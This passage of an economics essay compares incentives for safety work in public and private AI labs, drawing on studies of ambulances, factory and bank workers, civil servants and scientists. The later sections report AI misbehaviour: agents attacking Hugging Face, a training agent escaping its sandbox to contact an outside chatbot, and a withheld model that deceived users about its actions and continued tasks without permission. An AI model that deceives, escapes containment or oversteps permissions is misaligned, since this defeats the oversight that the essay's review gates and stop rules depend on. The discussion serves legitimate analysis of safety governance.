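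The most direct evidence about ownership comes from Stockholm, where public and private ambulances served the same streets. *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) used calls from 2009 to 2016 to compare patients who had called from the same small area, about 190 by 140 metres. Because dispatchers normally sent the nearest available ambulance, whoever owned it, the comparison was close to a randomized experiment.

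The private ambulance firms did better on what the contracts measured. Their crews responded to a dispatch 8 per cent faster and reached the patient 7 per cent faster. The county could fine a firm whose crews were slow to set off, but no fine depended on whether patients survived. Patients served by a private ambulance were 0.42 percentage points more likely to die within three years, on a base of 31 per cent. That is a relative increase of 1.4 per cent, or about 420 extra deaths among each year's patients.

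Out of every 1,000 patients, about 310 would die within three years after a public crew attended and about 314 after a private one, a difference too small for any manager to notice from experience. Finding it took years of records on a whole county, whereas anyone with a stopwatch could see that the private crews were faster. In AI labs, differences in safety work could also be much harder to see than differences in speed, and a lab that releases a few models a year doesn't have hundreds of thousands of cases to compare.

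Private crews left about 13 per cent of patients at home, compared with 10 per cent for public crews, and identified fewer cases of heart and circulatory disease. The crews did not differ on cardiac arrest, which is hard to misdiagnose. The firms received a fixed payment however many patients they took to hospital, so they had no direct financial reason to leave people at home. Knutsson and Tyrefors instead point to cheaper staffing. The private firms relied more on long hours, overtime and temporary workers, and gave less on-the-job training. Their staff also changed employers more often and had lower scores for cognitive skills, though some of these differences were not statistically clear.

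The study therefore supports the 1997 argument about private contractors who cut costs too far, but it doesn't show that any paramedic shifted effort from careful diagnosis to fast driving. A less experienced crew might miss a heart condition while trying just as hard. In AI, differences in staff skill would probably favour the private labs, which pay far more than a government and can attract more skilled people. A public lab with weak incentives and less skilled staff might do worse on unmeasured work, where the Stockholm public service did better.

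Private ownership does not always lower quality in health care. Knutsson and Tyrefors cite research in which private nursing homes in Sweden had lower mortality than public ones. They suggest that this result may differ from the one for ambulances because families can choose a nursing home but patients can't choose an ambulance. AI companies' customers can also choose their provider, but people harmed by someone else's use of a model have no such choice.

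### When substitution is large, small or reversed

None of these studies gives a value for the substitution rate k, because they measure results and k compares effort with effort. Knowing that defects rose from 2.4 to 3.2 per cent, for example, isn't enough to work out how many minutes of care a worker saved. The studies are more informative about the sign of k, which was positive for the hourly-paid factory workers and for the professors. In Kenya it seems to have been close to zero, and in India it was negative if the gains in science and social studies were real.

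Substitution was easiest to detect where workers had been earning nothing extra for quantity and nobody could trace careless work to them. It was small or absent where someone could trace careless work, as with the referees' recommendations to the editor, and where the extra measured work came out of free time. Rewards increased unmeasured work where people had been doing little of either task and the measured one was useful in itself. Responses can also differ within a group. Hong and colleagues note that when Fryer and Holden paid schoolchildren for academic performance, low achievers neglected other work but high achievers did not.

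The researcher with the odd transcripts resembles the factory workers in that nobody can say what her search is worth. She probably has little spare time, so any extra benchmark work has to replace other work, and raising a score may teach her little about why a model behaves differently in tests. These conditions suggest that k is positive. It would be smaller if colleagues could see how thoroughly she searches, which depends on the lab. k could be 0.5 or 0.1, and evidence from other occupations can't settle which is closer.

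These studies also mostly concern added rewards, whereas a government lab would offer less than its staff could earn elsewhere. The factory experiment is a small test of removing a reward, because half of the workers had the bonus first and lost it the next day. Their output fell from about 21 per cent above the baseline to 8 per cent above it, close to the 9 per cent for workers who had not yet had a bonus. Their defect rate was also no longer significantly different from the baseline. But they had worked for the bonus for only a day, and a researcher who has spent ten years building a reputation on benchmark scores may not return to the transcripts as readily when the reward for raising scores disappears.

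## Evidence on how much people work when rewards are weak

When the Chinese factory workers lost their bonus, their output soon fell most of the way back to its old level. The rival prediction is that researchers in a government lab would slow down in the same way and also neglect the odd transcripts. In the earlier worked example, cutting α from 1 to 0.2 reduced the researcher's total effort by about a third. Evidence from other jobs can help us judge whether a fall that large is realistic and where people direct their remaining effort.

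### Windscreen fitters and bank staff

Until January 1994, Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, paid its installers by the hour. Over the next 18 months it moved them in stages to a piece rate that averaged $20 per windscreen. It guaranteed about $11 an hour to anyone who would have earned less on the piece rate. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) used the company's computer records to follow 3,707 installers through the change.

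Installers fitted 2.69 windscreens a day on hourly wages and 3.23 on piece rates. After allowing for the month and year, Lazear estimated a gain of 36 per cent overall and 20 per cent for individual workers who switched. These are differences in logarithms, equivalent to ordinary gains of about 43 and 22 per cent. His published article (2000) gives the overall gain as 44 per cent.

The smaller figure is the better guide to effort. The rest of the gain partly reflects changes in who worked at Safelite, and may also reflect which branches switched first. Departures rose by about a fifth after the change, but the most productive installers became less likely to leave compared with slower ones. Average paid sick leave fell by almost 60 per cent because installers who took a lot of it had left and Safelite had hired people who took less. Individual installers took about as much as before, so the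 fall is not evidence of a large response to incentives.

If the effect is equally strong in reverse, an installer who moved from piece rates to an hourly wage would fit about 18 per cent fewer windscreens, which is a smaller loss than in the worked example. The gain from piece rates grew over an installer's first year on them, so it wasn't a novelty effect.

Safelite could count windscreens, though. In Lazear's model of hourly pay, the firm sets a minimum output and dismisses people who repeatedly miss it, so everyone does at least that much. A government lab could set a similar minimum for benchmark work. It could also require a researcher to spend ten hours a week on the odd transcripts, but it couldn't enforce how carefully she read them. With weak rewards, she would still have to do a minimum amount of capability work, but her safety work would depend almost entirely on her own motivation.

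The threat of dismissal can enforce a minimum only while the employer can dismiss people. In *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, Ichino and Riphahn (2001) followed 858 white-collar workers for a year. A large Italian bank had hired them between January 1993 and February 1995, and they gained protection against dismissal after their first 12 weeks. The number of days they missed per week more than doubled once the protection began. The journal version of the paper reports that the increase was clearest among the 545 men.

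The timing is the main reason to think job protection caused the change. As Ichino and Riphahn point out, absence jumped. It would have risen smoothly if new employees had gradually stopped trying to impress their managers, or had slowly learned how much absence their colleagues tolerated. But the jump doesn't measure how much work the bank lost. Someone whose absence doubles from one day in a hundred to two reduces her working time by only about 1 per cent. Some people may also have come to work ill during their first 12 weeks, in which case part of the later absence was sensible.

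### Civil servants in Nigeria and Ghana

The evidence from public administration is less favourable to the rival prediction. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) combined engineers' independent assessments of 4,700 Nigerian government projects with a survey of how each organisation managed its officials. Most of the projects involved construction (Rasul and Rogger, *Managing bureaucrats*), and Nigeria has largely kept the civil-service structures it inherited from Britain.

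Rasul and Rogger scored each organisation on how much autonomy its officials had and on its performance management, meaning how closely it tracked and reviewed performance and whether it rewarded achievement. In an early draft, which the World Bank's *What makes bureaucracies work better* summarises, an increase of one standard deviation in autonomy went with a 14 per cent higher completion rate, while the same increase in performance management went with a 12 per cent lower one. If strong incentives simply made officials work harder, we would expect more performance management to go with a higher completion rate.

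These are correlations, because nobody assigned management practices to organisations at random. A ministry whose projects keep failing may respond by monitoring its staff more closely, which would make monitoring look harmful even if it helped. A ministry with able staff may also be more willing to give them autonomy. Rasul and Rogger recorded how complex each project was, which makes it less likely that the closely monitored ministries merely had harder projects, but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

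The working-paper version of *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* also offers evidence that the negative relationship arises because officials have several tasks and their incentives are poorly targeted. The incentives depend partly on managers' subjective judgements, which gives officials a reason to spend time pleasing the manager. This is close to Holmström and Milgrom's argument, except that the neglected work here was easy to see, such as a clinic without a roof. Officials neglected it because they had stronger reasons to attend to other things.

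Rasul (2017) reports the same pattern in a later study of 3,628 projects in Ghana. The Ghanaian organisations shared the same civil-service rules and were close together in the capital, so national institutions can't explain why some finished far more of their projects than others. The replication makes it unlikely that the Nigerian result was due to chance, but it has the same difficulty separating cause from effect. Rasul describes the earlier findings as "robust partial correlations", which seems right.

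For a government AI lab, the result on autonomy may matter more than the one on incentives. In Nigeria, organisations that gave officials more autonomy also tended to monitor them more, with a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 between the two scores. On the early figures, an organisation one standard deviation above average on both would complete only about 2 per cent more than average. A lab that abolished bonuses but made its researchers seek approval for every experiment might gain little. The Nigerian figures don't show that weak rewards are enough to get work done, since officials never started 38 per cent of the projects.

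### Patient incentives

Research differs from fitting windscreens because good researchers often fail. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models an agent who succeeds or fails in each of two periods. She can use a method she knows (exploitation), try a new one that may turn out better (exploration) or shirk. The employer sees only her results.

For example, a researcher might have a usual method that succeeds half the time and a new method that is equally likely to be useless or to succeed 90 per cent of the time. The new method then has a 45 per cent chance of success in the first year. If it works, she keeps it and has a 90 per cent chance in the second year. If it fails, she goes back to the usual method. Over two years she can expect 1.13 successes if she tries the new method and 1 if she doesn't, so the lab would like her to try it. The table shows what she can expect to earn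 from a bonus of $10,000 per success, depending on when the lab pays it.

| When the lab pays | Usual method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| First year only | $5,000 | $4,500 |
| Both years | $10,000 | $11,300 |
| Second year only | $5,000 | $6,800 |
| Never | $0 | $0 |

A bonus for early success discourages exploration. If the lab drops that bonus and keeps the one for later success, the advantage of exploring rises from $1,300 to $1,800, even though the lab pays less in total. If the lab never pays a bonus, the researcher has no financial reason to prefer either method, and she shirks because work is a burden in Manso's model.

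The claim about government labs tends to blur the difference between weak and patient incentives, shown in the last two rows. Under weak incentives, a person's pay stays the same whatever she achieves. Under patient incentives, she isn't penalized for early failures and is rewarded well if she eventually succeeds. A civil-service salary also carries no penalty for early failure, but it lacks the reward for eventual success. That reward may have to be large, because a researcher who did nothing in the first year and used her usual method in the second would still expect $5,000. The extra $1,800 has to compensate her for all the additional work of exploring.

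In Manso's best contract for exploration, the lab pays nothing for a success in the first period, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The lab may pay for an early failure, but only when failure is better evidence of exploration than two successes are. In the example, exploring raises the chance of an early failure only from 50 to 55 per cent, but it raises the chance of two successes from 25 to 40.5 per cent, so the lab should pay for two successes. Paying for failure makes sense only for much riskier ideas, and even then the lab must also offer a large later reward, because people who do nothing also fail.

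In this model, the threat of dismissal stops people from shirking, as it seems to have done at the Italian bank, but it also pushes them towards methods they know will work. Which effect is larger depends on how much harder exploration is than ordinary work. *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) gives academic tenure as an example of job security that encourages exploration. Manso adds that tenured researchers often get explicit rewards for long-term success too.

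The employer also has to give prompt feedback and keep its promises over several years. A series of one-year contracts costs more than a single long-term contract and sometimes can't motivate people to explore at all. A government lab could offer secure jobs more easily than most companies, but a new minister or a smaller budget could cancel a promised reward before anyone had earned it.

People may avoid risky projects even when they have been explicitly promised that failure will be tolerated. Manso describes how Bank of America used 25 branches to test new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30 per cent. Only 10 per cent of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader said they were trying to win over the rest of the bank and feared that too many failures would turn it against them. Researchers who want their colleagues' respect may likewise choose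 projects that are unlikely to fail, even if their contracts allow for failure.

Ederer and Manso tested the model in a laboratory experiment. One group of participants got a fixed wage, another got a share of all the profits they made in a simulated business, and the third got a share of the profits from the second half only. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, people on the fixed wage ended in the best business location 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for those who shared all the profits. The fixed wage therefore led to better exploration than ordinary profit-sharing, which supports the claim about civil servants. But people who shared only the later profits did better than both other groups, and a game that lasts an hour or so is weak evidence about whether people on a fixed salary keep trying for years.

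People's willingness to explore may also depend on things that Manso's model leaves out. In Rosokha and Younge's *Motivating Innovation* experiments, conditions that made people want to avoid losses led them to try exploring more. Simulated players who understood the task perfectly showed no such effect. Tolerating failure is therefore probably not the only way to encourage exploration, and how an employer presents a reward may matter as well as when the employer pays it.

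### Biologists with time to fail

The best evidence on incentives that give scientists time and tolerate early failure comes from American biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large charity, appoints investigators for renewable five-year terms and lets them change direction when a project isn't working. Its first review is fairly lenient, and investigators who lose their appointments get funding to wind down their work. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder, gives shorter grants for specified projects and is less forgiving of failure at renewal.

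Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards but relied on ordinary federal grants. The HHMI investigators published about 40 per cent more articles than would be expected from the comparison group, and nearly twice as many in the most cited 1 per cent. They also produced about a third more flops, articles that did worse than any they had published before their appointment. We would expect more hits and more flops from people who were taking more risks.

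HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the comparison scientists whose earlier records most resembled those of HHMI investigators. But the institute's reviewers may have noticed promise that didn't show in publication records. An appointment also brings money and prestige, so the study can't isolate the effect of patience. The difference in the most cited work is large enough that patience probably explains some of it, but how much is unclear.

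HHMI investigators face a demanding review by leading scientists, who can end the appointment, and success brings a further term and a greater reputation. The scheme is therefore not evidence for weak incentives. A permanent civil-service post without such a review would resemble an HHMI appointment for the first few years and then differ from it more and more. A private lab could also copy the scheme by funding a safety team for five years and judging its work at the end.

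Patient incentives, which reward success even if it takes years, can support some hard-to-measure safety work, especially the development of new methods. Research on how to read a model's internal workings, for example, may fail for three years and then produce a method that everyone uses. Patient incentives do much less for routine checking, such as reviewing odd transcripts, because a careful search never produces a visible success if there is nothing to find, however long the employer waits.

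### Drug firms that rewarded basic and applied research

Scientists at pharmaceutical companies divided their time between finding patentable compounds and building longer-term knowledge, but the companies could count only the compounds. Some of that knowledge was skill in observation. *Balancing Incentives in Pharmaceutical Research* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2004) describes a Japanese researcher who identified a promising compound by noticing a change in how a rat's whiskers twitched. Until the late 1970s, most firms paid researchers largely through fixed salaries, as they should under Holmström and Milgrom's theory. Researchers developed many powerful drugs in this period, so fixed pay didn't stop them from doing useful work, but no comparison shows whether they would have done more under a different scheme.

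In 1978 Squibb announced captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that its scientists had found by testing compounds against a specific biological mechanism instead of giving them to animals and watching the effects. As firms adopted this approach, the long-term knowledge they needed became more like university science. They could now judge a researcher's basic work by her publications and her standing among other scientists, and some began to base promotions on both.

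Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (1999), in *Balancing Incentives*, asked whether firms that rewarded basic research by basing promotions on scientific reputation also rewarded applied research more strongly. They used internal records from ten firms between 1975 and 1990, and interviews to score how much each firm's promotions depended on scientific reputation. They measured rewards for applied research by how much a team's budget rose after it produced more patents than expected.

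The budgets of teams with better-than-expected patent results grew by more than those of other teams. The difference was $350,000 in firms that put more weight on scientific reputation and $190,000 in firms that put less weight on it. The theory predicts this pattern for the same reason that Holmström's salesperson needs similar rewards for both tasks.

Ten firms is a small sample, and the result disappeared when Cockburn and colleagues allowed each firm to have its own typical response to patents. Much of the pattern therefore came from differences between firms, which might have had other causes. Their 2004 revision covers nine firms. In it, they found a stronger relationship after controlling for fixed differences between research programmes, but they were still cautious about reading much into it.

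The study also records what employers rewarded, not how hard people worked, so it can't test the rival prediction directly. It is more relevant to how long weak rewards would last. Some drug firms moved away from them once they could judge basic research, which suggests that those firms had used flat pay because they couldn't measure research well, not because they thought it was the best way to run a laboratory. If safety research became easier to judge, a government lab tied to civil-service pay might be unable to make the same change, and a private lab could then overtake it.

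### Researchers who could leave

Leading AI researchers get competing job offers worth millions of dollars, which are rare for windscreen fitters and junior bank staff. This difference changes which of the findings apply to the researchers.

On a flat salary, a sought-after researcher would probably reduce her capability work by less than the 18 per cent fall in effort that the Safelite study implies. Career concerns would still give her a reason to do that work, but not to investigate the transcripts. The rival prediction may therefore be right about her safety work, even if it is wrong about her total effort, unless she cares about safety work for its own sake.

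The bank study applies even less to someone who could find another well-paid job within weeks. She has little reason to fear dismissal, so protecting her from it should change her behaviour only slightly. Protection could matter more for junior staff, or for everyone if the AI industry shrank.

Safelite's results on turnover apply much better to labs. Its most productive installers became relatively more likely to stay when pay rose with output, so a lab that offered flat pay should expect the researchers with the best outside offers to be the most likely to leave, except for those who valued the lab's work enough to turn down the money. The Nigerian and Ghanaian studies are of little help here because they cover officials with very different careers, but a lab might keep more of its staff by giving them the kind of autonomy that was associated with better results in both countries.

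Outside offers could also undermine patient incentives. In the earlier table, a bonus for second-year success made exploring worth $1,800 more to a researcher than using the usual method. If other labs hired people based on their first-year results, the usual method would become more attractive, because it gives her a 5 percentage point better chance of an early success. If an early success brought her better offers worth $36,000, the $1,800 advantage of exploring would disappear. Private labs can easily pay that much more. To compete, a government lab would have to raise its own reward for later success, but civil-service pay scales are designed to prevent such raises.

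## Ways to protect hard-to-measure safety work

A lab can protect the search of the odd transcripts without the lab changing owners. It can give the search to someone who does nothing else, set aside computing power for it, or refuse to release a model until the search is finished. It can also change how it pays and judges the people responsible. These changes are narrower than state ownership, which would alter everyone's rewards at once, and a government lab could adopt most of them too.

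### Separate jobs

The last part of the 1991 article covers how to divide tasks among workers. Holmström and Milgrom imagine two identical workers and many small tasks, some of which the employer can measure much more accurately than others. Every task is equally tiring per hour, so, as with Holmström's salesperson, one task that is hard to measure limits the rewards for a worker's whole job.

The employer does better by giving one worker all the tasks that are hard to measure and the other all the tasks that are easy to measure. Difficulty here means the variance of the noise in a task's measure divided by the time the task needs, with the measure scaled so that an extra unit of effort always raises it by one. The worker with the easily measured tasks gets strong rewards and works harder, while the other gets weaker rewards and a lighter load. The two should never share responsibility for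 a task, because both would then bear the risk from its noisy measure.

An AI lab could give one team bonuses for raising benchmark scores and pay another a salary to read transcripts, so that nobody would lose a bonus by reading transcripts. The salary wouldn't give the second team a reason to read carefully, but the lab would then need strong motivation for safety only in the people on that team.

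This example uses a lab of 100 researchers and the earlier cost function, with k and m₁ both equal to 0.5. A researcher who does only capability work does α + m₁ units of it, and one who does only safety work on a fixed wage does m₂ units. The numbers are invented. Each cell gives the lab's total capability effort, then its total safety effort.

| Arrangement | Staff who care a lot about safety (m₂ = 1) | Staff who care less (m₂ = 0.4) |
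|---|---|---|
| Mixed jobs, private rewards (α = 1) | 133 and 33 | 150 and 0 |
| Mixed jobs, government rewards (α = 0.2) | 27 and 87 | 67 and 7 |
| 80 on capability (α = 1), 20 on safety | 120 and 20 | 120 and 8 |
| 50 on capability (α = 1), 50 on safety | 75 and 50 | 75 and 20 |

Separate teams work well for staff who care less about safety. In mixed jobs at the private lab, these staff do no safety work, but a separate team of 20 does 8 units. The private lab then gets slightly more safety work than the government lab and still does nearly twice as much capability work.

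Separating safety and capability jobs is wasteful when staff care a lot about safety. A private lab with 100 such staff in mixed jobs gets 33 units of safety work and 133 units of capability work. With separate jobs, it would need 33 people to do the same amount of safety work, and the other 67 would do only 100 units of capability work. Mixed jobs produce more because, with k at 0.5, an hour on a second task is less tiring than another hour on the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result doesn't include this benefit because they assume that changing tasks gives no rest.

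In this model, separating jobs produces more safety work for a given amount of capability work than cutting everyone's bonus does if k(α + m₁) is greater than m₂. This is also the condition under which a researcher in a mixed job stops doing safety work altogether. So a lab whose capability researchers have stopped looking at transcripts has a reason to try separate teams. It can do better still by choosing the more motivated researchers for the safety team. If half the staff were of each type, mixed jobs at the private lab would produce 142 units of capability work and 17 of safety work. Twenty safety researchers chosen from the more motivated half would produce 20 units of safety work, and everyone else would produce 120 units of capability work.

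Some safety work can't move to another team because it is part of doing capability work well. For example, the engineer who sets up a training run decides whether the grader will see the model's reasoning, which made the difference in Google's small run. Holmstrom and Milgrom accept that a factory worker may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed, however the employer divides the jobs. Separate teams could even worsen this neglect, because under the theory the capability team should get stronger incentive pay once someone else has the unmeasured tasks. In the illustration, a motivated researcher whose capability job still includes some safety decisions puts 0.33 units of effort into them when α is 1, but none when α is 1.5.

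OpenAI has tried both arrangements. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, in May 2024 and moved them to other research groups. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes thought that no longer separating these researchers from the others might help, but that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority. These views could both be right, since researchers who sit with the capability team can more easily influence a training run but are also easier to move onto other work when a launch is late.

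A separate safety team is failing if its reports change nothing. A lab could count the training runs it changed because of a safety finding, and check whether the safety team heard about each run before it started. Private labs have more to gain from separation because they can pay the two teams in different ways. Where staff are paid on a civil-service scale, everyone's formal rewards are already weak, so separation mainly keeps managers with deadlines from taking the safety team's time.

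### Reserved computing power

A safety team with no computing power can do little, however well the lab designs its jobs. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". With a reserve like this, a safety team should not have to compete for chips against projects with better evidence of success.

The team never got close to that amount, according to six people familiar with its work who were interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI gave the team far less than promised in its quarterly computing budgets, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. Tech Brew, citing a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

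The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the final year. In any case, it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its computing power grew quickly after that, OpenAI could have kept the promise in full and still devoted almost all of it to other things. For example, if the company had 100 units in the first year and tripled its computing power annually, it would have 4,000 units over four years. Twenty units a year would be only 2 per cent of that total, and five units a year would be 0.5 per cent.

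Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of chips began. Five said it got worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, in which the team's co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, had taken part. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. A reserve is supposed to keep a team's resources from depending on a powerful individual, but this one seems to have depended on Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for more chips.

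No frontier lab appears to have made a comparable public promise since. Anthropic's 6 per cent figure was a measurement, and the company did not promise to maintain it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* put the computing power needed to monitor its models at roughly 20 per cent of what those models used to run. That is a lot of computing power, but it goes to monitoring models at work, so a researcher with a new idea about the odd transcripts couldn't use it.

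If a lab promises to reserve a share of its computing power for safety work, a breach is much easier to detect than careless research, because the lab's own records show who used which chips. The promise would have to specify the total that the share is taken from, the period it covers and the type of chip, and an outsider would have to check the records for relabelled projects. A legislature can write the reserve into a government lab's budget and have public auditors check it. A private lab could give an outside auditor the same access, but its managers could more easily withdraw from the arrangement. The legislature could also cut its reserve the following year, but it would have to do so in public.

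### Review gates and stop rules

An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this idea to explain bureaucratic rules. A firm can let a salesperson on commission run personal errands during working hours, because the commission gives her a reason to return to work, but it has to be stricter with an office worker on a fixed wage. The model therefore predicts more restrictions where performance is hard to measure, and a government lab with weak rewards would probably need more of them than a private lab.

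A review gate is one such restriction. Nobody may release a model until reviewers have approved the safety work, so the people who want to release it also need that work done. An unfinished search of the transcripts, for example, would delay the launch.

OpenAI used both gates and stop rules in 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In early August it tightened security around its Astra model and announced that it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its own rules required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Later that month it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and gave safety and alignment projects priority in moving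 to its new, more secure research environments.

The same announcement described a stop rule. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, unlike at NASA.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent training on search tasks found a way out of its restricted environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took about another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Either staff had classed the alert as less than critical, or they had missed their own 30-minute limit. OpenAI then stopped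 training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher running the model hasn't written a way to stop it.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages for a model: research in a sealed environment, use by the company's own staff, and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, had gone further, arguing that labs should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would form a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star",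 so its existing reviews are not full safety cases.

A safety case, which is a written argument that a model is safe, could protect work on odd transcripts better than a list of test scores does. A model can pass every test on a list without anyone asking why it behaves well. Someone writing a safety case must address any evidence that the model can tell when it is being tested, or hope that the reviewers don't know about it.

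OpenAI's gate has stopped at least one product. In September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more often continued tasks without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). This is good evidence that a private lab will give up revenue for safety. But tests had already revealed the model's faults, so the case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a suspicion that nobody had investigated.

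Gates also depend on tests that can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that had been through the company's tests and then failed in new ways when staff began using it. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Releasing a model in stages limits the damage from such failures if the dangerous behaviour appears while only staff are using the model.

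The people who decide whether a model can launch may also want it to launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of advisers recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject the advice. A safety committee of the board oversees those decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's structure. The two requests show that the committee is not purely ceremonial, but they don't show whether it should have asked more often.

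If a review gate never stops anything, the work may be excellent or the reviewers may be weak. Better signs of trouble are an accident that someone had warned about in a review, or a record of leaders repeatedly overruling their advisers. Outsiders can look for these signs only if the lab keeps the reviews and gives outsiders access to them.

State ownership could make a gate weaker. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that these duties conflicted. A minister responsible for both a national AI lab and its reviewers would have the same conflict. A government that only reviews private labs has no launch of its own to protect, though it may still want its country's companies to win.

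### Executive pay tied to security

Managers decide much of what a lab works on, so a company could reward them for safety without changing its researchers' pay. Microsoft tried something similar with computer security. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior American officials through Microsoft's systems, and a US government review board later called the intrusion preventable and the company's security culture inadequate. In May 2024, Microsoft said it would tie part of its top executives' pay to progress on security. The following month, its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that this progress would determine a third of the individual performance element of the executives' bonuses.

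The amounts have been small compared with the executives' total pay. For the year to June 2024, before the new formula took effect, chief executive Satya Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures, and the board roughly halved it to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63 per cent to $79.1 million, mostly because of share awards. The bonus cut was about 6 per cent of the total he would otherwise have received.

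By April 2025 Microsoft reported that the equivalent of 34,000 engineers had been working on security full time, and that five of its 28 security objectives were nearly complete. But in July 2025 attackers used flaws in its SharePoint software, which Microsoft's first fix had not fully closed, to break into hundreds of organisations, including the agency that runs America's nuclear weapons programme. We can't tell from this whether the bonuses worked. Microsoft had also faced a damning public report and anxious government customers, either of which might have produced the same effort. And without that effort, there might have been more break-ins.

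Tying executive bonuses to safety objectives suits work that has milestones, such as moving every system to stronger passwords. But an executive with a target for transcript searches could order more of them without anyone reading more carefully, and other safety scores can be distorted in similar ways. If executives keep meeting their objectives while outsiders keep finding serious faults, the company is probably paying for the wrong thing. Private labs can offer executives substantial bonuses, but civil-service labs usually can't. A contractor that runs a public lab can, however, earn a fee for safety.

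### Deferred and recoverable pay

A hidden fault in an AI model may cause harm long after its developers have received their bonuses. Banks faced the same problem when traders and lenders earned large bonuses on deals that failed years later. Regulators responded by requiring banks to hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for several years. Since 2015, United Kingdom rules have also required banks to be able to recover a bonus for at least seven years after awarding it.

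Deferring pay allows time for evidence of harm to emerge, but it does little about harm that is unlikely or hard to trace. Suppose a manager has $1 million in deferred pay and can order a check that cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If an accident has a 50 per cent chance of being discovered before she is paid, and investigators then have a 50 per cent chance of tracing it to her decision, the check protects an average of $2,500 of her pay. Missing a launch date could easily cost her more. A longer delay could at most double the amount protected.

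After its fake-account scandal, Wells Fargo's board took back about $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, and about $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run its branches. But it acted only in 2016 and 2017, although newspapers had reported the pressure on branch staff in 2013. Investigators could also count the fake accounts and trace them to a sales policy, but they might not be able to do that with the harm from neglecting a transcript search.

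Recoverable pay can also discourage people from reporting problems. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company or even mentioned the clause. Kahn reports that fear of losing shares was one reason some of his sources wanted to remain anonymous. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, and that OpenAI had never used it and was changing it. Although the clause had nothing to do with safety failures, it shows why managers who would like to silence a critic should not have the power to recover pay.

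A scheme that cuts bonuses when faults are found later gives managers a reason not to look into their old decisions. If a new search of the transcripts could reveal a fault in last year's model, everyone whose bonus depended on that model would prefer the search not to happen. The people who search would therefore need pay that no finding could reduce, and the lab could let managers keep more of their bonuses if they report their own mistakes early. The scheme is failing if outsiders discover most of the faults, or if staff report fewer problems once their pay is at risk.

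This option works better in a private lab, where staff already wait years for valuable shares. A government lab would have little to hold back except ordinary salary or pension, and few people would accept a job on those terms. Rival labs could weaken either scheme by compensating recruits for whatever they gave up by leaving, as banks often did.

### Judgement by expert peers

A lab could promote researchers for careful work instead of dramatic findings, since colleagues can read a researcher's notes and judge how carefully she searched. Universities and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute already rely on expert judgement.

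Expert reviewers may favour their friends. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found in 1997 that when Sweden's Medical Research Council scored applicants for postdoctoral fellowships, those with a connection to a committee member got higher scores than equally productive applicants without one. Women also had to be about two and a half times as productive as men to get the same score. The council had barred members from scoring people they were connected to, but the other members seem to have raised those applicants' scores. The field of AI safety is small, and many of its experts have worked together, so a lab that excluded close colleagues from its panels might still see favouritism.

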